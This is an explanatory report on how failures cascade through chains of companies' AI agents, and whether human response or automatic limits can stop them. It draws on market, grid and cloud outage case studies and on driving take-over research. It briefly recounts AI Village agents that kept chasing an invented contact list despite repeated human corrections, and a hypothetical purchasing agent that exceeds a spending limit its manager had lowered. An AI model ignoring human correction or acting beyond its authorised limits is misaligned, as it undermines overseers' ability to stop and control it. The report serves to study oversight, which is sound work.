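# Stopping fast failures that spread between companies' AI agents: human response time and automatic limits

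## How companies' AI agents form chains, and what it takes to stop one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent keeps working and adjusting its approach until it finishes the job or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses much the same definition and does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

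Some of an agent's tools connect it to other agents. When one agent's output sets off the next agent's action, the agents form a chain, which can run through several companies with no person between the steps. Nobody has to retype an order or wait for office hours, but a wrong order moves through the chain as fast as a right one. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each affected part causes others to fail or act wrongly. People need time to notice, understand and halt a cascade. When do they have enough time before it causes serious harm, and when must automatic limits act first?

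### From a request to a payment

One company's agent can ask another's for something simple, such as a price. It can also delegate a task by giving the other agent a goal and letting it work out the steps. As they work, the agents make tool calls, which are structured instructions to software, such as to enter an order in the accounts. Eventually one of them starts a payment.

Open protocols now exist for all of this traffic. The best known protocol between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, joining the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Common protocols spare businesses from building a custom connection for every pairing, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol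 gets a new home* (2026) explained. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and another agent reads the card and delegates a task without a human arranging the handoff, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

Google Cloud and PayPal are adding a payment authorisation layer called the Agent Payments Protocol. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026. It lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy on their behalf, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched equivalent services over the same period.

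It is harder to say how much business moves this way. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) claimed production use across multiple industries, but that is the project's own claim, and a company can support a standard without placing orders over it. Several of the uses that the Agentic AI Foundation names are on phones, such as Huawei's assistant handing tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents deliberately, even internally. The closest thing they found to automated trade between companies is half-automated. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents book freight for operators such as DHL, but the supplier is still a person, and the carrier usually is too.

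When buyers and sellers both use AI agents, the agents can form a short, ordinary supply chain. A retailer's purchasing agent monitors stock levels and orders from a supplier's sales agent. The sales agent accepts the order and books a truck with a carrier's agent. The order triggers a payment from the retailer to the supplier, and the booking triggers one from the supplier to the carrier.

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a stock file and orders goods that the retailer already has. The agents further down the chain still do their jobs properly, since the sales agent has a valid order from a good customer and the carrier's agent has a valid booking. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of system non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. How quickly the mistake grows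 depends on the fan-out, the average number of further actions that one action sets off. If the fan-out is above one, wrong actions multiply from round to round until money or stock runs out or someone intervenes.

### Before, during and after

A company can step in at several points. It can require approval before an action, so that a buyer at the retailer reads each order before it is sent. This is the surest protection, but it loses most of the time that automation saves, so Reid and colleagues suggest reserving it for consequential actions, such as purchases above a certain value.

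A company can also let its agent run and intervene when something looks wrong. The crudest tool for this is a kill switch, which lets a person or a program stop an agent or cancel its pending actions at once. Some evidence suggests that people move from approving actions to intervening as they get used to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest, which seems fair for programmers sitting in front of a screen, but a purchasing agent that reorders stock overnight may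 have no one watching it.

The remaining option is to repair the damage by cancelling the order, sending back the goods and claiming the money. Within one company, this can be as easy as restoring a saved state. It is rarely that easy between companies, because the supplier may already have shipped the goods or committed its own subcontractors. The retailer cannot reverse those steps alone, and Reid and colleagues note that its remedies (cooperation, contract disputes and the courts) all move at human or legal speed. A clearance period reduces the problem by adding a delay between agreeing a transaction and making it final, during which either the buyer or a program can still cancel.

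Automatic limits apply in the middle of this sequence, while the agents are running. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given time, and a spending cap limits the money that an agent or group of agents may commit. A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity, such as orders per hour or the price paid, passes a threshold. All three can cause a false halt, an automatic stop when nothing was wrong. A false halt leaves shelves empty, so nobody can set every limit as tight as possible.

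### Six parts of the time to stop

The time to stop a failure runs from the first wrong action until the last effect has stopped. It has six parts: detection, alerting, understanding, decision, action (such as pressing a stop button) and the spread of the stop signal.

Detection ends when a person or a monitor picks up a sign of trouble. In the retailer's case that may take a while, because every order is well formed and every payment clears. Alerting then lasts until the sign reaches someone with the authority to act, who may be asleep or have two hundred other alerts waiting.

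Chains differ from single machines most in how hard they are to understand. The retailer's staff can see their own agent's orders, but the reason trucks keep arriving lies partly in the supplier's records and partly in the carrier's, and the three sets of records cannot be linked unless the companies arranged for it beforehand. The protocols do not yet solve this problem. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Schifter (2026) reports that when Eon, a cloud data company, ran A2A, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough information about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. She would still choose it again. Companies can at least measure how long it takes people to understand a workflow. Reid and colleagues propose timing reviewers as they reconstruct completed ones.

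Then somebody has to decide with incomplete information, knowing that a mistake could have serious consequences. People may not intervene even when they have time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, during the Iraq war. Its operators had one minute to override it but chose to trust it.

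Once people have detected and understood a failure, stopping it is usually quick, provided they have a control that works. Telling an agent that it is wrong may not stop it. In 2025 four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. Reid and colleagues recount that humans told the agents repeatedly that the list did not exist. People had understood the problem early, but the search still took more than eight hours of every agent's time before a person stepped in to end it.

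The last step is spreading the stop signal to every agent still working on the mistake. An agent that has launched helpers may leave them running when it shuts down. In-flight actions, which are instructions an agent sent to another system before it stopped, still take effect. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a manager cuts a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while it is negotiating for servers. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit even though the manager acted in time.

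The time to harm runs from the same first wrong action until losses exceed what the operator can tolerate. People can contain the failure only if the time to stop is shorter. An automatic limit saves time in the middle of the sequence because its designers did the understanding and deciding when they chose the threshold, and nobody has to be woken up. But it still needs something to measure, and its stop signal still has to spread.

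### Who can stop what

How far a stop signal can travel depends on who governs the agents that receive it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the retailer owns the purchasing agent, the forecasting agent that supplies its figures and the warehouse agent that receives its deliveries, it can shut them all down without an outsider's consent. Shutting them down cleanly is an engineering problem, because the shutdown has to pass down to any helpers, for example.

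Federated governance means that several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, set either by a treaty among themselves or by a marketplace's terms. The retailer can stop its own agent from placing more orders, but it cannot stop the supplier's agent from booking trucks for the orders it already has. The supplier can do that if it knows about the problem. The marketplace may also be able to intervene by holding transactions for a clearance period or pausing all trading. These powers exist only if the parties wrote them into the agreement and built the systems to use them.

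In open environments there is no such agreement. The supplier's agent might have found the carrier's agent in a public registry that morning. No central party has the authority to order a shutdown, and the retailer may not know whom to call. The retailer can control only its own exposure, by setting hard limits on how often its agent acts and how much it commits, and by adopting a policy on which unknown parties it deals with at all.

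A company can be wrong about which setting it is in. The retailer may have built and tested its purchasing agent to haggle with human sales staff. When the supplier starts using its own agent to negotiate, the retailer becomes part of a system it does not govern, even though the retailer has changed nothing.

### Too fast for people?

Hammond and colleagues argue that AI agents will act too fast for people to oversee. Agents that act on their own have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop, so firms will deploy them, and the agents will interact more as deployment spreads. In trading, competition has already produced automated agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them. Those people struggle to react when something goes wrong, as in the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect more instability wherever there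 are more fast-moving agents. In mathematical models, even a few fast elements can make a mostly slow system change suddenly, though they concede that it is unclear how well such models fit the world.

The comparison with trading is weaker for other kinds of business. A trader makes money by acting a millisecond early, but a retailer gains nothing by reordering detergent a millisecond early, so the pressure for speed ought to be much lower. Companies still have reasons to take people out of the chain, because people cost money and don't work around the clock. An unattended chain can be just as hard to stop in time as a fast one.

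Those who think people can respond in time have better data on current practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among those who answered each question, 66% could tolerate responses that took minutes or longer, and 68% had systems that ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible.

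These figures matter, but they are weaker evidence about chains than they first seem. Most of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed served people, and only about 8% served other software. The tolerance for delay measures how long a user will wait for an answer, not how fast an agent can do damage. The interviewed teams reported that even agents that took minutes to respond outpaced human workers tenfold, and an agent that needs five minutes for each action can still take 96 actions in an eight-hour night. The limit of ten steps before a human looks also applies to only one agent, and in a chain the next company's agent starts its own count.

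Anthropic's numbers have a similar gap. The company could examine tool calls only individually, not how they combined. Entering a purchase order, for example, counts as reversible, but only until a supplier ships the goods. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, yet 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. The numbers may also overstate the risk, since customers may have people checking results later, where Anthropic can't see them.

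Both studies also predate the first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026. Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025, and Anthropic's study covers late 2025 and early 2026. The more recent consultations by Reid and colleagues also suggest that most agents in use today are slow enough, or restricted enough, for people to supervise. Nobody has yet measured a chain like the retailer's with agents at every link. The general argument about speed is of little help for such a chain, so the operator has to estimate its own time to harm and time to stop.

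## Timing past cascades in markets, power grids and cloud services

Nobody has yet published a timeline of a failure in a chain like the retailer's, but investigators have reconstructed cascades in markets, power grids and cloud services minute by minute, and some to a fraction of a second. Four are especially useful here: the American flash crash of May 2010, the trading error at Knight Capital in August 2012, the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 and the Amazon cloud outage in October 2025. The worst of the damage took half a minute in one case and most of a day in another. Each time, either an automatic safeguard was missing or one that worked as designed made the failure worse.

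### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically. Bad news from Europe had already unsettled the markets that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment firm began using an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale lasted about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size that took price and time into account had lasted more than five hours.

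Tying sales to volume works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. But such firms rarely hold what they buy for long, and they soon began selling, largely to one another. In 14 seconds just before the low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The algorithm counted all of that trading as volume, so it sold faster.

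People still argue about how much blame the fast traders deserve. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records of every E-mini trade over four days. They found that high-frequency traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts on offer at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. In a falling market it deepens the fall and leaves market makers, who would usually absorb some of the selling, with losing positions. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They suspect that the practice also makes markets more fragile by driving up market makers' costs, but could not measure this because the CFTC had closed its data to academics.

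By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes the E-mini rose by 6.4%. The sell program kept running for several minutes into the recovery, until it had sold everything.

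Slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) prepared that month also show the rebound starting at the pause. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the rebound, but there is good reason to think it helped, because the fast traders could not pass contracts around for those five seconds and anyone who thought the price too low had time to place an order. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short if real news were driving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and colleagues want exchanges to use short pauses more often, each followed by a coordinated reopening.

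The pause covered only the futures market, and the worst disruption in many individual shares came after it. Trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but many stopped trading at about the same time, leaving sellers with hardly any buyers. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a set price, and these added to the selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

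The New York Stock Exchange also had its own brake, which switched a share from automatic trading to a slower process when its price moved too far too quickly, giving people time to step in. Other exchanges had no such brake and kept trading at full speed. Some of them also declared "self-help", which let them bypass an exchange that was slow to respond, in this case NYSE Arca, the New York exchange's electronic sister exchange. Leibowitz (2010), in *Written Statement of Larry Leibowitz*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the company that owned the New York exchange and Arca that the trouble grew worse because some marketplaces were not interacting with one another.

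The owner had an obvious interest in this explanation, which also leaves a lot out. Many of the worst-hit securities were exchange-traded funds, which traded mainly on electronic markets where the New York brake did not apply. Still, the design had a real weakness, because if one exchange slows down and others do not, impatient sellers can go to the others, where there may be even fewer buyers. Regulators soon required trading halts in individual shares to apply on every exchange at once.

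### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened next.

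The missed server still held Power Peg, an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. The old routine also no longer stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted traded shares to another part of the system and had not tested Power Peg again.

Knight's software first detected the fault about an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., it sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not intended these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

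In the 45 minutes or so after trading opened at 9:30, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. This left it with unintended positions of $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. Getting out of them cost more than $460 million.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. That figure is a little misleading, because the loss depended on the prices at which Knight later unwound the positions. The positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, or about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where they accumulated. At the average rate, the account would have passed that limit within a second.

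Exceeding the limit triggered no automatic response because Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The limit could work only if an employee noticed the breach and acted. Senior staff did see a large position building up as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

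Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, but the old routine then ran on those servers too, and they also began to flood the market with orders. The repair would have been reasonable if the new code had been at fault. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

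Of the four cases, Knight's is the clearest argument for an automatic limit. People noticed the problem almost immediately but still needed 45 minutes to stop it, and they spent most of that time trying to understand it. A block on new orders once the account passed $2 million would not have required anyone to understand the problem. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and an SEC rule in force since July 2011 required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset limits on capital.

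In an earlier incident, in October 2011, one of Knight's desks accidentally traded on data left over from a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders for a different reason.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel's factual report, *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), gives the times of many of the events to the millisecond.

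The blackout was a failure to control voltage. Grid equipment is built for a certain range of voltages, and the voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators can absorb it and hold the voltage down, so if a generator that is doing this disconnects, the voltage around it rises.

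In the half hour before the collapse, the grid operators were dealing with two periods of swings in power and voltage across the grid, the first starting just after 12:03 and the second at 12:19. They damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, among other measures. This was the correct response to the swings, but it left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage and gave the operators less room to handle the next problem.

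At 12:32 the voltage on Spain's grid began to climb, and small generators began disconnecting. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of solar and wind generation. About 19 seconds later, solar plants near Badajoz producing roughly 730 megawatts also disconnected. Solar and wind plants in several other provinces followed within two seconds, bringing the total loss to more than 2,000 megawatts in 21 seconds.

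To avoid damage, each plant disconnects when the voltage at its own connection gets too high. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further without them and pushed more plants past their thresholds.

The grid's last automatic defence also failed to stop the collapse. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and automatic schemes cut off customers in stages until supply and demand balance. The schemes in Spain and Portugal began to act at about 12:33:19. They were built to correct a shortage of power, but not the high voltage that had caused this one. Cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so the schemes made the high voltage worse. The whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24, which was 27 seconds after the disconnection near Granada.

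One automatic disconnection did contain the damage. At 12:33:21 protective devices cut the alternating-current lines between Spain and France because the two grids had fallen out of step. Spain lost its last support from the rest of Europe, but the cascade stopped near the border.

After the blackout, Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, argued that some plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level they were required to withstand. The electricity companies replied that Red Eléctrica had not scheduled enough plants that could control voltage. In its final report, published in 2026, the panel blamed a combination of factors, including the oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and the rapid disconnection of generators. If that is right, no single disconnection caused the blackout, because the danger came from the combination of the plants' settings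 and the way the grid managed voltage.

Nobody could have detected, understood and stopped this cascade in 27 seconds. People made their useful decisions before it, when they chose the protection settings and which plants would run that day, and after it, when they restored the grid. Restoration took until shortly after midnight in Portugal and about 4 a.m. in Spain.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

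Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, storage and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia began to fail. AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), gives times in Pacific time. It describes the company's mistakes in some detail, but no outside body has checked it the way investigators checked the other three cases.

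The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into a list of network addresses. Because the addresses change constantly, AWS had automated the updates. One program, the planner, wrote a new plan whenever the list needed to change. Three copies of another program, the enactor, applied the plans independently, so that updates would continue if one failed.

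That night one enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another enactor had applied a much newer plan. The slow enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. The fast enactor then began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan because it was many versions out of date. That plan was now in use, so at 11:48 p.m. DynamoDB's main entry in the directory went blank.

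Each program had done what its designers intended. The slow enactor and the purchasing agent in Reid and colleagues' server example failed in the same way, as both checked only once, at the start.

The empty entry also left the automation unable to repair itself, so people had to step in. AWS's engineers traced the failure to DNS by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began, and restored all the directory information by 2:25. But other automated systems had been failing in the meantime, and they did not recover when DynamoDB did.

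The system that manages the physical servers on which customers' virtual machines run failed next. It keeps a lease on each server and has to renew it regularly, which it could not do without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew a very large number of expired leases at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", in which a system works at full capacity but finishes almost nothing.

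AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other remedies, engineers began at 4:14 a.m. to slow incoming requests and restart some machines, which cleared the queues. They had restored all the leases by 5:28. The network then became the bottleneck because it took a long time to pass on the settings for all the new virtual machines.

This delay triggered another safeguard, the health checks run by AWS's load balancers. Load balancers spread traffic across many machines and stop sending it to any machine that does not respond to a check. Some new machines were healthy but not yet properly connected, so they failed one check and passed the next. The load balancers kept removing and restoring them, which overloaded the checking system. In some cases the automation took whole groups of machines out of service while customers needed the capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched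 off the automatic removal, and the healthy machines returned to service. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., more than 14 hours after the first failure.

AWS then disabled its DNS automation for DynamoDB worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This is in effect a rate limit on a safety mechanism, and it might have been useful in Spain, where nothing limited how many plants could disconnect at once. But a power plant may be damaged if it stays connected at a dangerous voltage, whereas a cloud provider can keep a possibly faulty machine running for another minute with little harm.

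### How retries multiply

The collapse of AWS's lease system is one example of a common problem with retries. Most software retries a failed request, which is sensible if the failure is temporary. But when several layers of software retry independently, the retries multiply.

Suppose a customer's click passes through five services, the last of which queries a database, and each service makes up to three attempts before reporting a failure. If the database is down, the fifth service queries it three times and then reports failure to the fourth. The fourth service tries the fifth twice more, bringing the total to nine queries. Retries by the third service raise the total to 27, by the second to 81, and by the first to 243 (3^5), all from one click. Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer, uses an example of this kind in *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* (2019).

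The load multiplies fully only if every query fails. If each query fails half the time, independently of the others, the fifth service usually gets an answer within three attempts, and the layers above it rarely have to retry. The database receives only about twice its normal load. That rises to about 10 times normal if 90% of queries fail, and about 91 times if 99% do. A system can therefore cope with quite a high failure rate and then deteriorate very suddenly.

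In practice, failures are correlated, because overload causes more of them. When an overloaded database rejects queries, the retries add to its load and it rejects more. This loop can continue after the original fault is gone, as it did with AWS's leases. Brooker's remedies include retrying at only one layer, waiting longer between attempts and capping the number of retries.

A repeated order can cost money, not just waste capacity as a repeated database query does. If the retailer's purchasing agent receives no confirmation and orders again, the supplier may ship the goods twice. The companies can prevent this by giving both attempts the same reference number, so that the supplier's system detects the duplicate. That works only if the agent treats its second order as a repeat. An agent that gets no answer might instead change the quantity or go to another supplier, which would make the two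 orders look unrelated.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

| | Flash crash, 2010 | Knight Capital, 2012 | Iberian blackout, 2025 | AWS outage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 2:32 p.m., large automated sale | 9:30 a.m., market opens with old code on one server | 12:32 p.m., voltage climbs; first large loss at 12:32:57 | 11:48 p.m., directory entry goes blank |
| **How harm grew** | Futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes | Over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes; loss of over $460 million | Collapse 27 seconds after the first large loss | Database failed at once; other services failed over the following hours |
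| **When people noticed** | During the fall | At the market's opening; 97 earlier emails went unheeded | Operators were managing earlier swings, but had no time to react to the collapse | Within 50 minutes they had found the cause |
| **What people did** | Cancelled extreme trades after the close | Searched for the cause; one repair made things worse | Restored the grid | Repaired the directory, slowed requests, restarted machines |
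| **Automatic safeguards** | Futures pause helped; firms' separate pauses drained the market | Limit not connected to orders | Plants' protection spread the failure; disconnection from France contained it | Health checks removed working machines |
| **What ended it** | Five-second pause in futures; buyers returned to shares later | Knight stopped sending orders | Grid collapsed | Over 14 hours of manual repair |

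These cases most resemble agent chains in that most of the individual actions were valid, like the supplier's acceptance of the retailer's mistaken order. Knight's trades had real buyers and sellers, the Spanish plants were protecting their equipment, and AWS's clean-up program deleted a plan that was out of date. A monitor that checks one action at a time would have found little wrong in any of these cases. It would have had to compare actions, for example by detecting that Knight was still trading on an order it had already filled.

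The Knight and AWS failures also suggest that much of the time needed to stop a failure is spent understanding it. Each company owned all the systems involved and could examine its own records, yet Knight needed 45 minutes to stop its orders and AWS needed 50 minutes just to find the first cause. In an agent chain, the records are split between firms, so these times are probably closer to a minimum than an average for a failure of similar complexity.

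The cases differ on whether an automatic stop would have helped. Knight's rivals would have received fewer wrong orders if its system had cut itself off, whereas a Spanish power plant that cut itself off raised the voltage at the remaining plants. A stop is likely to contain a failure when it removes a source of trouble, but it can spread the failure when it removes something that others rely on, especially if many parts respond to the same signal at once.

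In a supply chain, an automatic limit could stop a failure or spread it. A spending cap on a retailer's purchasing agent would stop its wrong orders. But suppose several suppliers' agents stop accepting orders when demand jumps. Buyers' agents would turn to the suppliers that are still open, and the extra demand would make those suppliers stop too. Buyers would then be unable to get any goods because each supplier had protected itself.

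The comparison is weakest on speed. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, while an agent that takes five minutes over each action would complete nine in the same 45 minutes. The agent could still do serious damage if each action were expensive or the fan-out were high. With a fan-out of two, where each wrong action causes two more, one wrong action leads to 512 in the ninth round. But this assumes that every agent keeps finding someone new to deal with, and an ordinary supply chain runs out of suppliers and trucks long before the ninth round.

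Commercial agents' work is also less urgent than running a power grid, which must balance supply and demand from one second to the next. An order for detergent, for example, can usually wait an hour, so companies can use clearance periods and manual checks that a grid operator has no time for during a collapse.

Markets and grids have shared measurements that agent chains lack. An exchange sees every trade on its own market, and a fall in frequency is visible across a whole grid. The retailer, the supplier and the carrier have no comparable number to check for signs that their chain is in trouble. The exchanges were also able to cancel 20,000 trades in an evening because their members had accepted common rules, and AWS could slow down requests because it owned the machines. Companies whose agents met through a public registry would have neither power.

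Language models also behave less predictably than the software in these four cases. Power Peg would have sent the same orders every time, so an engineer who understood it could have predicted exactly what it would do next. An AI agent, unlike Power Peg, might notice that an order for 40,000 bottles of detergent makes no sense and query it. It might also respond to a blocked order by looking for another supplier. A cap on the agent's total spending would cover orders to the new supplier, unlike a limit on orders to one supplier.

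## Measuring how long people take to notice and stop

A retailer has to time its own staff, because it cannot use Knight's 45 minutes or AWS's 50 as an estimate for them. It also has to time each part of the response separately. "Resolved in 40 minutes" could mean that someone slept through an alarm for 35 minutes or that a team spent 35 minutes searching the wrong records, and a louder alarm would help only in the first case.

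The six parts of the time to stop lie between seven moments, most of which leave a record somewhere.

| Part | Starts when | Ends when | Where to find the end time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | The agent takes its first wrong action | A monitor or a person picks up a sign of trouble | Monitoring log, or the first complaint |
| **Alerting** | The sign appears | Someone with authority to act has seen it | Acknowledgement in the paging system |
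| **Understanding** | That person sees the alert | They can name the agent and what it is doing wrong | A note in the incident chat |
| **Decision** | They know what is wrong | They decide to stop it | The same chat |
| **Action** | They decide | They operate the control | The control's own log |
| **Spread** | They operate the control | The last effect halts | Records of suppliers, carriers and banks |

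The first and last moments are the hardest to establish. Nobody notices the first wrong action when it happens, so staff have to search back through the agent's log for it, and the longer they search, the earlier the action they tend to find. The last effect may be a truck turning round two days later, which only the carrier has recorded. The companies also need to agree on a time zone. AWS published its timeline in Pacific time, so a supplier in Rotterdam would have to shift every entry by nine hours to compare it with its own logs.

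Alerting ends when a person sees the alert, not when the system sends it. If it ended at sending, Knight Capital's staff would count as alerted an hour and a half before the market opened.

### The quickest responses

The best measurements of people taking over from automation come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In nearly all of them, the participant sat in a simulator while the car drove itself, until an alert went off or a hazard appeared. Take-over time ran from that signal until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It includes the time to notice and understand the signal, decide and act, but not any time the car's sensors might need to detect a problem.

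The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which doesn't include the differences between individual drivers. The fastest average was 0.69 seconds. The slowest was 19.79 seconds, from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

In experiments that compared a short time limit with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with the long one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and settle into their seats, which would help explain the countdown result. A company that times its staff on low-priority alerts will therefore measure how long they choose to take, which may be much longer than they need. It should record how urgent each alert looked to the person who received it.

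Other conditions made a similar difference. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. They also responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts that made a sound or vibrated than to purely visual ones, although only a handful of studies tested this. These effects are large relative to the average of 2.72 seconds and would probably persist in an office, though a delay of a second or so wouldn't matter to a retailer. A supervisor would probably respond more slowly if she were busy with other work, had never stopped an agent before and got the warning only as a coloured box on a dashboard.

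It is clearer that alerts help than how much they help. Zhang and colleagues found that, within single experiments, drivers with an alert took over about 0.6 seconds faster. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with 64.7% shorter take-over times, a far bigger effect. In a simple average of all the results Zhang and colleagues collected, however, drivers with an alert were slower, taking 2.75 seconds compared with 2.40 for drivers without one. This is probably because experiments with alerts also tended to have more highly automated cars, longer time limits and drivers busy with something else.

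A company can make the same mistake when it compares its teams. The team with the best alarms may well be the slowest to notice and stop failures, because it was given those alarms for having the most difficult agents. It is safer to compare one team's times before and after a change.

Some failures trigger no alert. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, lists these silent failures among the factors that significantly affect take-over time. They are also the closest match to the retailer's problem, where every order is well formed and the screen shows no warning.

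Average response times obscure the most important cases, because crashes come from the occasional very slow driver, such as one who has fallen asleep. Experiments also generally left drivers who never responded out of their averages. Zhang and colleagues did find that response times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. So whatever slows people down probably also makes them harder to predict. Quick responses aren't always safe either, since in some studies drivers who had little time braked or steered dangerously.

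The 2.72 seconds for drivers leave out most of the work of a person supervising 30 purchasing agents. A driver has one car, can see the road and knows that the alert means "take the wheel". The supervisor has to find out which agent is misbehaving, read its orders and weigh the consequences of a false halt. The figure is best treated as a lower limit for someone who is already paying attention and knows what to do.

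### Watching for something that rarely happens

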